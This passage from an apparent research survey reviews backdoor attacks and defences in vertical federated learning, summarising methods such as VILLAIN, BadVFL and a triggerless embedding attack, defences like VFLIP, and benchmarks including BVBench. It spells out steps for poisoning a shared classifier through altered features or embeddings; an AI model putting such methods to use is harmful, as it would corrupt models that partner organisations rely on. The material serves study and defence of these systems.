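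| Dataset | 2 parties | 4 parties | 8 parties | 16 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 94.9% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 65.6% | 23.6% |
| ImageNette (photos) | 92.8% | 80.6% | 62.2% | 36.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 99.6% | 85.0% | 59.1% | 37.3% |

With eight parties, the success rate had fallen to about 60% on the three photo datasets, although Bai and colleagues describe it as high up to that number. The attacker also became worse at finding the target class. On CIFAR-10, the share of correct selections fell from 96% with two parties to 65% with sixteen.

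Defences from ordinary machine learning didn't help much in these tests. Pruning, which removes parts of the network, lowered the attack's success only when it also damaged the model. Smoothing each embedding by blending neighbouring numbers did more harm to the model than to the backdoor. On MNIST, the strongest smoothing reduced ordinary accuracy from 96.2% to 37.9%, while the attack still succeeded 91.9% of the time. An active party could detect the swapping by looking for two customers with identical embeddings, but the attacker can avoid detection by adding a little noise to each copy.

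Since the active party can't look for outliers by comparing one party's embeddings directly with another's, Bai and colleagues suggest comparing each party's embeddings with its own earlier ones. This could work because an attacker may not poison every round.

### Hiding the trigger in the features

Two attacks from 2023 share the name BadVFL. In the one by Naseri and colleagues, the attacker alters its raw features and lets its bottom model compute the embeddings. It needs more labelled examples than VILLAIN, such as 40 photos for CIFAR-10 and 400 for CIFAR-100. The attack works as follows:

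1. The attacker trains its own classifier on the labelled examples and uses it to infer the labels of the training samples.
2. It chooses a source class and a target class, for example dogs and cats. The trigger should make the model mistake dogs for cats.
3. It puts a small mark on copies of its dog images, at the spot where its classifier is most sensitive to changes.
4. It replaces some of its cat images with altered ones whose embeddings are close to those of the marked dogs.

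The active party labels the altered images as cats, which is correct as far as it knows. The top model therefore learns to classify that kind of embedding as a cat. Marked images of dogs produce the same kind of embedding, so the model classifies them as cats too.

The table gives the results with two parties and randomly chosen classes. The percentages in the headings are the share of target-class samples that the attacker altered.

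| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy, 10% altered | Attack success, 10% altered | Attack success, 1% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81% | 77% | 85% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74% | 70% | 78% | 47% |
| CINIC-10 | 73% | 69% | 74% | 55% |
| Criteo | 71% | 67% | 79% | 58% |

In a dataset with ten equal classes, altering 10% of one class alters 1% of all samples, which is the rate used in the VILLAIN tests. BadVFL had a lower success rate than VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 and reduced the model's accuracy more. The Criteo results need particular care because the task has only two classes and the unattacked model is wrong on 29% of samples, so the attacker would often get the answer it wants without any backdoor.

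The attacker also has to decide when to stop inferring labels and start planting the backdoor. In 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, switching after round 60 gave a success rate of 85%. Switching after round 10 gave 35%, because the inferred labels were still poor, and switching after round 90 gave 37%, because the top model had too little time to learn the backdoor. A passive party doesn't control how long training lasts, so a real attacker might have to guess when to switch.

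The attack succeeded more often when the two classes were similar. On CIFAR-10, using dogs and cats instead of airplanes and automobiles raised the success rate from 85% to 89%, although the model would mistake some dogs for cats even without the attack. With labelled examples from only four of the ten classes, the attacker still succeeded 84% of the time, provided those four included the source and target classes.

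With ten parties and twice as many altered samples, one attacker succeeded 77.1% of the time on CIFAR-10. The model's accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 84.1% without an attack. Two attackers who each used part of the trigger succeeded 78.2% of the time, and the model's accuracy was 80.3%. The active party would see only the final accuracy and might not know that honest parties would have produced a better model.

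Two defences reduced the attack's 85% success rate in the two-party test. When the active party added noise with a variance of 1 to the embeddings, the rate fell to 42% with almost no loss of accuracy. When it discarded the most unusual 10% of embeddings in each class, the rate fell to 34% and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. But for the second defence, Naseri and colleagues told the active party how many samples the attacker had altered. A real active party would have to guess, and if it guessed high, it would discard more honest samples.

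VILLAIN withstood noise in the embeddings much better than BadVFL did, possibly because the two attackers place their triggers in different places. The VILLAIN attacker writes a pattern directly into the embedding and can strengthen it, whereas the BadVFL attacker makes a small change to the features and relies on it having the right effect later in the model.

*Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) presents the other attack called BadVFL. The attacker takes samples of the target class, replaces their features with features from other classes, and then adds the trigger. The new features don't indicate the target class, so the top model has to use the trigger to predict the label.

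This attack depends heavily on knowing the labels. In the tests in *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024), the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the training labels, but only 30.6% of the time when they had to infer them. The attacker who knew the labels also poisoned more samples and started earlier, which accounts for some of the gap.

### Attacks on encrypted training

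Gradient replacement and VILLAIN both rely on gradients for individual samples, which the encrypted protocols described earlier hide. Bai and colleagues leave attacks on such protocols to future work.

In BAEVFL, a 2025 attack on encrypted protocols described by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker starts with known samples of the target class and infers other labels from the embeddings that its own bottom model produces. It then adds a trigger designed for the target class to its own features. Encrypting the messages doesn't prevent either step because both take place on the attacker's side.

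Encryption also rules out most of the defences designed for feature-partitioned learning, because they need to inspect the embeddings.

### An attack without a trigger

In *Is the Trigger Essential?*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) question whether the attacker needs to plant a backdoor at all, since a passive party can change its embedding at prediction time.

The attacker follows the protocol throughout training but saves the embeddings its bottom model produces. Embeddings of the same class tend to form clusters, and the attacker uses a few labelled samples to identify which cluster belongs to which class. It then finds the centre of the target class's cluster, amplifies it and varies it slightly to get a set of false embeddings. To change a prediction, it sends one of these in place of the real embedding.

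This resembles the replay attack of Qiu and colleagues, but the 2026 attacker has labelled samples, so it doesn't need to see the model's probabilities. Calling the attack a "backdoor" stretches the usual meaning of the word, because it leaves no false rule in the model, but the attacker gets the same result.

Across five datasets, Liu, Lou and colleagues report that their backdoor attack had success rates 2 to 50 times higher than those of three earlier attacks. Their attack also worked well with 32 passive parties and one set of labelled samples. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier attacks can't have succeeded more than 50% of the time under these conditions. The original VILLAIN and BadVFL papers reported much higher rates with two parties, so the results probably depend heavily on the setting.

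Eight existing defences had little effect on the triggerless attack. Most defences act during training, when this attacker has not yet done anything malicious. Liu, Lou and colleagues also designed a defence for the prediction stage, but it worked poorly on the more complex datasets.

### Letting the parties' embeddings vote

VFLIP, a defence proposed by Cho and colleagues, compares the parties' embeddings at prediction time. It relies on a clean-label attacker using its trigger differently after training. During training, the shop adds the trigger only to customers who repay, and their bank records mostly look sound. Later it adds the trigger to someone whose bank record shows large debts, a combination that was not in the top model's training data.

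After training, the active party takes all the embeddings from the last pass through the data and trains an autoencoder on them. This network learns to predict one party's embedding either from all the others or from a single other party's. At prediction time, the active party uses it as follows:

1. It predicts each party's embedding from every other party's embedding, one at a time.
2. If the real embedding is too far from a prediction, it counts one vote against that party. The threshold is usually two standard deviations above the average distance in training.
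3. If the votes exceed half the number of parties, it removes the embedding.
4. It reconstructs all the embeddings from the remaining ones and passes them to the top model.

The final step also weakens small triggers that escape the vote, because the autoencoder replaces even the embeddings that passed.

The next table shows the results against VILLAIN when the attackers knew the training labels. One of four parties was malicious in the first test and three of eight in the second.

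| Dataset | Attack success, 4 parties: no defence / VFLIP | Accuracy, 4 parties: no defence / VFLIP | Attack success, 8 parties: no defence / VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% / 2.8% | 75.5% / 73.9% | 100% / 5.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 100% / 2.3% | 62.4% / 61.1% | 100% / 2.2% |
| ImageNette | 97.4% / 1.9% | 72.3% / 69.3% | 99.8% / 3.1% |
| NUS-WIDE | 100% / 6.3% | 82.4% / 80.5% | 100% / 7.9% |
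| Bank marketing | 100% / 9.4% | 93.7% / 90.9% | 100% / 17.1% |

VFLIP was least effective on the bank marketing data, the only tabular business records in the test. Columns of customer data may be less closely related than pieces of a photo, which would make it harder to predict one from another and make the votes less reliable. One dataset isn't enough to confirm this explanation, but it fits the earlier finding that defenders can correct embeddings only as far as the parties' features overlap.

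The voting rule also fails in the most common kind of federation, which has two parties. Removing an embedding requires votes from more than half the parties, but each party can receive at most one vote, so the active party could never remove an embedding, however strange. With eight parties, including three attackers who protect each other, all five honest parties must vote to remove a false embedding.

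Zhao and colleagues list VFLIP among the defences that rely on clean reference embeddings, but Cho and colleagues trained its autoencoder on poisoned data. The defence requires the weaker condition that the trigger doesn't often appear with other classes during training.

An attacker who knows about VFLIP can try to train its autoencoder to accept the trigger. Cho and colleagues tested an attack that added the trigger to some samples from classes other than the target in the last pass through the data. The attack did slightly better against VFLIP, but the top model also learned that the trigger didn't always mean the target class, and the success rate without a defence fell sharply.

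VFLIP might also detect the triggerless attack, since an embedding typical of one class would not match the other parties' embeddings for a customer in a different class. Detection is less likely when the parties' features are unrelated. *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (2025) concludes that the defences available by then either don't account for the latest attacks or have limited effect.

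### Searching the training records for a trigger

*Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that works with two parties because it compares samples within a class rather than comparing parties with each other. The active party keeps all the embeddings from training and sets aside some samples that it assumes are clean, which made up 5% of the training data in the experiments.

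For each class, the active party selects the samples that the model classifies correctly and sorts their embeddings into two clusters. It treats the smaller cluster as suspicious. To guess the trigger, it subtracts the average embedding of the class's clean samples from the suspicious cluster's average. If the clean samples average (1, 2) and the suspicious cluster averages (1, 5), the guess is (0, 3).

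The active party then adds this suspected trigger to clean samples from other classes and counts how many the model now assigns to the class being tested. The class with the highest count is the likely target. Finally, the active party retrains the top model to classify samples correctly even when the suspected trigger is present. These steps don't require access to the other parties' bottom models.

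Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested two attacks. LRB, like the 2020 attack, exchanges information between samples with the trigger and samples of the target class. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Dataset | LRB: no defence | LRB: defence | VILLAIN: no defence | VILLAIN: defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 1.7% | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| NUS-WIDE | 95.9% | 4.9% | 100% | 2.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.2% | 10.8% | 99.9% | 5.7% |
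| ImageNette | 93.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The defence lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 3.5 points, and in some LRB tests accuracy rose.

The success on CINIC-10 is hard to attribute to finding the poisoned samples. Against VILLAIN, the method flagged 53% of the poisoned samples and 44% of the clean ones, only slightly better than chance, yet the attack's success rate fell to 5.7%. The averages may combine runs in which the search worked with runs in which it failed. Retraining on clean data may also have removed much of the backdoor by itself.

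Like some other defences, this method needs clean embeddings, and the active party can't be sure that it has any. An attacker could also mark more than half of the target class, which would make the honest samples the smaller cluster. Zhao and colleagues add that the method assumes a single target class, but an attacker might plant triggers for several.

Hu, Chen and Wang (2026) try to remove poisoned samples before training ends in *FILTER*. They consider an attacker who already knows enough about the labels that protecting them wouldn't stop the attack. In the later stages of training, the active party drops the samples identified as poisoned by two filters, one that uses the embeddings and one that uses the loss on each sample.

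Hu and colleagues tested this defence on five datasets against four attacks. They report that the attacks succeeded much less often, and that accuracy on clean data stayed close to that of models trained without the defence. Using two filters may be important, because Bai and colleagues found that a defence based on loss alone detected few of VILLAIN's poisoned samples. It assumed that poisoned samples have unusually low loss, but VILLAIN's didn't. Neither filter would help against the triggerless attack, whose training samples are all genuine.

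## Benchmarks that test attacks and defences under common conditions

In its developers' tests, the backdoor attack VILLAIN succeeded 98.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 with two parties. Zhao and colleagues reran it with the same dataset and number of parties for their 2026 benchmark, BVBench. It succeeded 10.0% of the time, the same rate expected from a trigger that has no effect, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

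Backdoor studies differ in their models and training settings as well as their attacks. Zhao and colleagues list the settings used for nine attacks and four defences. The top models have between one and four layers, and the bottom models range from a small convolutional network to the much larger VGG19. Some studies train with plain gradient descent and others with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Learning rates range from 0.001 to 0.1, and several papers don't report them. More than half of the methods have no official code.

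The attackers also start with different amounts of knowledge, ranging from one labelled sample in VILLAIN to samples of every class in the BadVFL attack of Naseri and colleagues. A higher success rate may therefore only mean that the attacker knew more.

### Photos cut in half

Researchers developed all of these methods with tests on CIFAR-10, cutting its photos into pieces to imitate separate parties. No company holds the left halves of photos while another holds the right halves. Researchers use such splits because, as *VertiBench* points out, privacy rules keep most real feature-partitioned data out of public view. *VertiBench* is a benchmark about how to divide features, and it describes a split by how important each party's features are for the prediction and how strongly the parties' features correlate.

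According to *VertiBench* (2023), the usual experiments cover only parties with balanced, strongly correlated features. When a photo of a dog is cut in half between two parties, balance helps an attacker, who gets about half of the useful information, and correlation helps a defender, because one half of the dog suggests what the other should look like. The shop and the bank would probably have less balanced and less correlated features, so experiments on cut photos could exaggerate the success of attacks and of defences that compare embeddings.

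### An early comparison of eight defences

In *VFLAIR*, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 11 attacks against eight defences under common conditions. Six of the attacks infer labels, two reconstruct features, one plants a backdoor, and two only make predictions worse, by adding noise or leaving out embeddings. The attack tests used halved images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and NUS-WIDE data in which the active party had 634 image features and the passive party had 1,000 tags. The data was therefore not equally divided in every dataset, although a survey by Ye and colleagues describes it that way.

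Without a defence, three label attacks and one feature attack scored above 0.97 out of 1. To compare defences, Zou and colleagues combined the attack's performance $A$ with the loss of model accuracy $\Delta M$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta M)^2}}.$$

A defence that stops the attack completely without any downside scores 1. Scores are averaged within each of the four types of attack, then across types.

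Three defences did well against a wide range of attacks. Mutual information regularisation (MID), which limits how much information about the labels an embedding can carry, did best, followed by Gaussian noise and Laplace noise. Their best overall scores on NUS-WIDE were close, at 0.751, 0.745 and 0.741 respectively. Zou and colleagues found that combining altered labels with rounded gradients was effective against label inference. Sending only the largest gradient entries also worked against most label attacks but did poorly against the backdoor attack.

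The rankings were similar on all three datasets, and changing the weight given to accuracy had little effect on them except at extreme weights. Systems with a trainable top model were less vulnerable than systems that only add up the parties' outputs. Making five local updates between exchanges also reduced vulnerability when no defence was in place.

The scores are harder to interpret. With equal weights, a defence that lowers accuracy by 20 points but stops the attack gets the same score as one that doesn't affect accuracy but leaves attack performance at 20%. Few banks would consider these equally good. The formula also treats zero as the ideal attack performance, although an attacker can always guess. For yes-or-no labels, Zou and colleagues measured how well the attacker ranked the samples, and guessing scores 0.5 on that scale. A defence that reduced the attacker to guessing without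 lowering accuracy would therefore score only 0.74. On NUS-WIDE, the leading defences scored between 0.73 and 0.76 against these attacks, so the attacker probably did little better than guessing.

The feature reconstruction scores on NUS-WIDE can't show whether the attacker learned anything. All the defences scored about 0.58 or 0.59, which is what the formula gives if the attacker recovers everything, and Zou and colleagues concluded that feature attacks are harder to defend against. But the attacker was trying to recover 1,000 tags, and a typical photo has only a few of them, so guessing that every photo has no tags would also produce a tiny average error.

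### Data that comes in separate parts

Two later benchmarks moved away from using photos cut into pieces. In 2024, Ye and colleagues noted that nobody had thoroughly studied how well feature-partitioned systems handle noisy data. *MARS-VFL* (2025) uses data from practical applications that already combine different kinds of features. It tests methods for efficiency, robustness and security, claims to be the first unified evaluation of robustness in this setting, and adds a new method as a baseline. Zhao and colleagues consider its coverage of backdoors limited, giving it one star out of three for attacks, defences and analysis.

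BVBench takes two datasets from *MARS-VFL* and three from *VertiBench*, and keeps CIFAR-10 for comparison with earlier work:

| Dataset | Content | Parties | Classes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Satellite images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KUHAR | Motion data from phones | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and tabular data | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
| Vehicle | Sensor readings of vehicles | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
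| NUS-WIDE | Features of tagged photos | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |

Zhao and colleagues trained every model for 50 passes through the data, with Adam, a learning rate of 0.001 and a two-layer top model. They implemented nine attacks and eight defences. The attacks include VILLAIN, both attacks called BadVFL, BAEVFL and the hijacking attack of Qiu and colleagues. Three others, BackSplitVFL, LMP and PMP, start with known samples of the target class and write the trigger directly into the embedding. The ninth, LFBA, comes from *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It is designed to interfere with the learning of ordinary features so that the model gives more weight to the trigger.

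### Attacks that work on one dataset and fail on another

To read the results, one needs to know what a useless attack would score. Zhao and colleagues measure the share of triggered samples that the model assigns to the target class, giving each original class equal weight and including the target class itself. They then average over the possible targets. Suppose the trigger has no effect and the model is the same for every target. With $C$ classes, the average is

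$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} P(\hat{y}=t \mid y=c) = \frac{1}{C},$$

because the probabilities of all the answers for a class add up to 1. The accuracy of the model doesn't matter. The first row below gives this baseline, and the others give the reported success rates.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with no effect | 10% | 25% | 5.6% | 20% | 33.3% | 50% |
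| BackSplitVFL | 88.0% | 100% | 72.1% | 98.8% | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| LMP | 92.0% | 69.4% | 36.4% | 58.3% | 96.2% | 100% |
| LFBA | 26.3% | 21.1% | 7.9% | 78.4% | 95.1% | 98.4% |
| BadVFL (replaced features) | 57.2% | 26.2% | 6.8% | 73.6% | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| PMP | 49.6% | 29.8% | 42.5% | 32.9% | 90.6% | 94.3% |
| Hijacking | 64.1% | 38.9% | 7.8% | 28.8% | 89.6% | 96.3% |
| BAEVFL | 68.1% | 27.5% | 5.6% | 27.9% | 33.3% | 70.0% |
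| VILLAIN | 10.0% | 15.1% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 40.9% | 55.3% |
| BadVFL (Naseri) | 15.5% | 7.9% | 5.3% | 20.4% | 36.6% | 49.9% |

Scores for the version of BadVFL that replaces features vary most, from 6.8% on KUHAR to 99.2% on NUS-WIDE. Different baselines explain only part of this range, because the attack was barely better than no attack on KUHAR and nearly perfect on NUS-WIDE. Some scores fall below the baseline, perhaps because poisoning made the model less likely to predict the target class.

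Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks are much weaker than earlier papers implied and that none does consistently well. But whether attacks are weak depends on the dataset. Four attacks that scored 26% to 64% on CIFAR-10 reached about 90% or more on both Vehicle and NUS-WIDE, so realistic data sometimes made attacks stronger. One attack, BackSplitVFL, did do consistently well, scoring at least 72% on all six datasets.

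The datasets also differ in their numbers of parties, classes and samples, so the results don't isolate the effect of natural splits. Isolating it would require comparing several splits of the same data.

VILLAIN failed on CIFAR-10 in BVBench, but it has worked in other studies. Liu and colleagues, in their tests of the triggerless attack, put VILLAIN's success on MNIST at 98.7% by one measure and 100% by another, and two groups testing defences got rates above 99% on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the common settings, but a difference in their implementation could also contribute. For the new datasets they mostly reused settings chosen for CIFAR-10, so BVBench measures how existing attacks perform without retuning. A real attacker might be able to adjust the trigger to its own data.

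### The cost to ordinary predictions

BVBench measures main-task accuracy by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's guesses for that class that are right. Each class has equal weight in the average, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

On Vehicle and NUS-WIDE, no attack lowered this score by more than half a point. On KUHAR, VILLAIN lowered it from 62.9% to 12.4%, and four other attacks each lowered it by more than 20 points. The largest losses on PTB-XL and Satellite were 17.8 and 13.4 points. An active party would be unlikely to deploy a model that had lost 50 points, but it might not notice a smaller loss.

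Most attacks on Satellite worked best when the target was the most common class. The bias grew when an attacker planted a trigger for every class at once. BackSplitVFL then succeeded every time for the most common class and never for the others. The bias might not hinder a dishonest shop that wants the model to predict "repay", since most borrowers do repay. It would be a bigger obstacle for someone trying to produce a rare medical diagnosis.

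### Labels, timing and other attackers

Zhao and colleagues used LFBA to test how much an attack depends on correct labels. On the Vehicle dataset, making the labels 20% less accurate could reduce the attack's success by more than 25%. On Satellite, the attack failed even with perfect labels. LFBA's own label inference worked well on Vehicle but poorly on Satellite and PTB-XL. The attack still succeeded 78.4% of the time on PTB-XL, so poor label inference doesn't always stop an attack.

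Gradients and embeddings also helped attackers infer labels at different times. Gradients grouped by class only early in training, while embeddings became useful later, once the bottom model was partly trained. A passive party can't easily tell which to rely on at a given point, because the speed of learning depends on a task it may know little about.

The success rates of some attacks also change from one pass through the data to the next. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% between two consecutive passes and was back at 100% two passes later. The trigger may have pushed every sample towards a single class that kept changing between passes. This would fit BAEVFL's average of 33.3% over the three targets, since such a trigger succeeds completely for one target and fails for the other two. A paper that tests only the final model could report a success rate of 100% or 0%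 for this attack, depending on when training stopped.

On the Satellite dataset, attacks that write triggers into embeddings worked better than those that alter features, whether the attacker supplied half of the top model's input or a sixteenth. This may be because the bottom model weakens triggers placed in the features. On the NUS-WIDE dataset, two attackers strengthened each other's attacks when they had the same target and weakened them when their targets differed.

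### Strong triggers stand out

The attacks that worked best in BVBench were also the easiest to detect. Zhao and colleagues take the largest absolute value in an embedding, $r$, and find the share $F(r)$ of that party's training embeddings with a value no larger. The stealth score is

$$S = \min\big(1,\; 2(1 - F(r))\big).$$

An embedding of ordinary size scores 1. One whose largest entry exceeds 99% of those seen in training scores 0.02.

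They then tested how well this score ranked attacked samples as more suspicious than clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result approached 1 for attacks with a high success rate, but fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time. The active party doesn't need the true labels to use this test. Results with and without labels had a correlation of up to 0.98.

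The link between an attack's success and its visibility helps an active party that can read the embeddings, and the score takes almost no computation. But none of the nine attacks was designed to avoid this test. The score would probably miss replayed embeddings, which are of normal size, and Tan and colleagues designed their attack to evade detectors. The link may therefore hold less well for future backdoors.

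### Stopping an attack and restoring the right answer

Suppose a bank sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk, and the shop's trigger makes a high-risk applicant look low-risk. If a defence changes the answer to medium, the attack has failed but the bank still has the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure utility recovery, the macro-F1 score on samples with the trigger.

For each dataset, the next table gives accuracy on ordinary samples, attack success and utility recovery, all as percentages. The last two are averages over the nine attacks. GBD is the 2025 test-time detection method mentioned earlier, and UBD is the label-consistency defence of Chen and colleagues.

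| Defence | KUHAR | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 / 20.5 / 27.2 | 83.7 / 73.7 / 35.7 | 78.1 / 82.8 / 49.4 |
| VFLIP | 0.3 / 6.2 / 0.3 | 22.4 / 33.6 / 21.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 41.9 |
| VFLMonitor | 26.2 / 7.1 / 16.2 | 62.5 / 29.0 / 31.8 | 76.7 / 60.1 / 73.2 |
| UBD | 50.6 / 21.5 / 28.5 | 83.1 / 72.1 / 31.6 | 76.9 / 72.5 / 59.0 |
| GBD | 60.0 / 15.2 / 26.0 | 81.1 / 37.6 / 32.1 | 74.0 / 71.8 / 47.9 |
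| Gradient noise | 40.9 / 15.7 / 22.2 | 82.7 / 57.2 / 53.7 | 75.9 / 54.4 / 71.6 |
| Normalised embeddings | 57.5 / 13.6 / 37.2 | 84.7 / 73.8 / 42.5 | 76.7 / 54.0 / 68.3 |

VFLIP's results show how misleading attack success rate can be on its own. On KUHAR, VFLIP reduced the success rate from 20.48% to 6.18%, the largest reduction of any defence, but accuracy fell from 62.81% to 0.31%, about what a model would score if it gave nearly everyone the same answer. On NUS-WIDE, the success rate was exactly 50.0%, and accuracy was 41.94% both with and without the trigger. A model that always gave one answer would get these figures if that answer were right for 72% of the samples.

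In tests by VFLIP's developers, accuracy fell by only about one to three points. A likely reason for the difference is that VFLIP replaces even honest embeddings with reconstructions, which are inaccurate when the parties' features are not closely related.

A defence can reduce an attack's success and still leave the active party with fewer correct answers. On the Vehicle dataset, VFLMonitor cut the success rate from 73.7% to 29.0%, but utility recovery fell from 35.7% to 31.8%. Gradient noise stopped fewer attacks but raised recovery to 53.7%, so an active party that compared only success rates would have chosen the defence that recovered less utility.

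Zhao and colleagues say that defences consistently fail to restore correct predictions, but on NUS-WIDE, VFLMonitor reached 73.2% on triggered samples, close to its 76.7% on ordinary ones. The task has only two classes, so rejecting the attacker's false answer leaves only the correct one. Many lending decisions also have two possible outcomes. For GBD, low recovery matters less if the active party can hold back a suspicious case and have someone check it.

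The results also cast doubt on earlier recommendations. Chen and colleagues reported state-of-the-art protection for UBD, but here it hardly changed attack success on KUHAR or Vehicle. Gradient noise, which resembles one of the defences that Zou and colleagues recommended, lowered accuracy by one point on Vehicle but by more than 20 points on Satellite, KUHAR and PTB-XL. Zhao and colleagues explain that gradients differ in size between datasets, so the same noise can be too weak for one and far too strong for another. They did not test MID, the top defence in the earlier benchmark.

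Protection also varied between classes and attackers. On Satellite, VFLIP reduced attack success to below 10% for three of the four classes but increased it for the most common one. When two attackers worked towards the same target, most defences made little difference. When the attackers had different targets, VFLIP could suppress one while helping the other.

### What a passive party knows

The strongest claim in the BVBench paper is that no existing backdoor attack is feasible under a practical threat model, in which the attacker knows nothing about the task and has no labels. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, because all the attacks need to identify some samples of the target class. The claim's importance depends on how many real federations fit the threat model.

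Even the attack that Shen and colleagues named "label-free" is on Zhao and colleagues' list of attacks that require knowledge of the target class. Both descriptions can be reasonable. An attacker might group similar samples and attach a trigger to one group without any labels, but it wouldn't know whether that trigger meant "repay" or "default".

The papers disagree more clearly about access to predictions. Zhao and colleagues reject the assumption that an attacker can see the probabilities, while the protocol that Pang and colleagues describe returns each prediction to all parties. In the system of Tan and colleagues, every passive party receives the predicted label and knows the type of task and the number of classes. Like Zhao and colleagues, they don't give passive parties the true labels or let the attacker see probabilities. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*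 goes further in one respect by considering outsiders who can see prediction outputs and query the finished model.

A predicted label is nearly as useful as a true one if the model is accurate. If a shop received 1,000 predictions from a model that was 90% accurate, it would have about 900 correct labels. It would get them after training, too late to plant a backdoor unless the parties retrain the model. It could use them immediately for the triggerless attack, which needs only a few labelled samples.

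The workflow Zhao and colleagues propose for future attacks also relies on some feedback. The attacker would group the training samples, plant a different trigger for each group, and watch the responses after deployment to learn what each trigger does. A shop might learn this without seeing any predictions if it could find out which applicants got loans.

The claim can't hold if the top model only adds the parties' outputs, because a passive party then knows the number of classes and can read the labels from its gradients. BVBench doesn't test this design because all its top models are trainable.

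The strict threat model therefore fits the maker of wearable devices from the earlier example much better than it fits the shop. An active party can bring its system closer to these strict conditions by using a trainable top model and keeping predictions to itself. But its partner will still know what the contract was about, and a passive party can make the model worse by sending false embeddings without knowing the task.

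### Systems outside the benchmark

BVBench covers neural networks and tasks in which each sample has exactly one label. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may use other tasks and protocols. The results don't apply directly to tree models such as SecureBoost, or to tasks that predict an amount, such as a customer's future spending. Encrypted systems would also need separate tests.

The five realistic datasets resemble real use more closely than photos split in half, but none contains the business records of separate companies. In KUHAR, for example, the two parties hold motion data from the same phones.

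## Evidence from surveys, deployments and public trials

Literature surveys, brief accounts of commercial systems and a government prize competition give some information about how companies run real federations and what goes wrong in them, which benchmarks on public data can't show. Much of this information is second-hand.

### The balance of research

Researchers often say that most security work on federated learning assumes sample-partitioned data. Pang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most existing attacks targeted sample-partitioned systems. In 2024, Yu and colleagues wrote that privacy research on feature-partitioned learning "lags far behind".

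Neither statement comes from a systematic count. Pang and colleagues cite 11 papers that attack sample-partitioned systems and four that attack feature-partitioned ones, but these are only the papers they chose to mention. Yu and colleagues list five earlier surveys of privacy in federated learning. Four deal mainly with sample-partitioned systems, and the fifth doesn't analyse feature-partitioned systems separately.

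Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik searched more systematically, looking in four databases for papers published between 2016 and 15 March 2023. They kept 122 and found another 14 through reference lists. But they searched only for work on split features, so they have no count of papers on split samples to compare with their total of 136. They report that papers on split features became much more common from 2019, after several years in which researchers had concentrated on split samples. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) compares 16 earlier surveys by their coverage of attacks, defences, software and applications, but not by how the data is divided. No reliable count of the two kinds of research appears to exist.

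General descriptions of the field do suggest an imbalance. *Linkage on Security, Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines federated learning as clients training their own models and sending the parameters to a server. A passive party without labels couldn't do this. The organisers of a US and UK government prize challenge introduced federated learning the same way on the competition site HeroX, even though one of their two tasks split the features between organisations.

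The claim is therefore probably true, but nobody has measured the gap. It may be shrinking, since model completion, dominating inputs, VILLAIN and both BadVFL attacks date from 2022 or 2023.

### Gaps in research on split features

Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik found very little research on backdoors and poisoning (corrupting a model with false training data) when features are split. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, later classified 23 representative papers. All 23 dealt with data privacy, six also with model security and two also with fair payment. The six security papers include three attacks: VILLAIN, the BadVFL attack of Naseri and colleagues, and the hijacking attack of Qiu and colleagues. The 23 papers are a selection, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

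When feature-partitioned learning lacks a defence, surveys sometimes borrow one from sample-partitioned learning. To counter backdoors, Wu and colleagues suggest an anomaly detector designed for the sample-partitioned setting, and they note that most defences against free-riding also come from that setting. Different parties' embeddings aren't directly comparable, so these methods would need redesign and testing before an active party could rely on them.

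Imperfect matching between the parties' records has also received little attention. Wu and colleagues studied it with WikiDBs, a collection of 100,000 databases built from Wikidata, the structured data project related to Wikipedia. They repeatedly drew 1,000 databases, treated each as a party and checked how well the possible partners matched:

| Match between two potential partners | Share of pairs |
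|---|---|
| All records match exactly | 0.2% |
| Some records match exactly | 3.5% |
| Shared columns, but no exact matches | 70.9% |
| No shared columns | 25.4% |

Most methods assume the situation in the first row. But these figures probably exaggerate the problem for a bank and a shop. The tables in WikiDBs have an average of 118 rows and aren't customer lists. Companies can choose partners that share many of their customers, and match those customers by phone number. Inexact matching is more likely for houses, products or routes.

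Matching errors would also make attacks harder to detect. If the system pairs Ana's bank record with another person's shopping data, the shop's embedding may look wrong for Ana even though the shop computed it honestly. The more often this happens, the weaker the evidence a strange combination of embeddings provides that a participant is dishonest.

### Credit scoring and advertising

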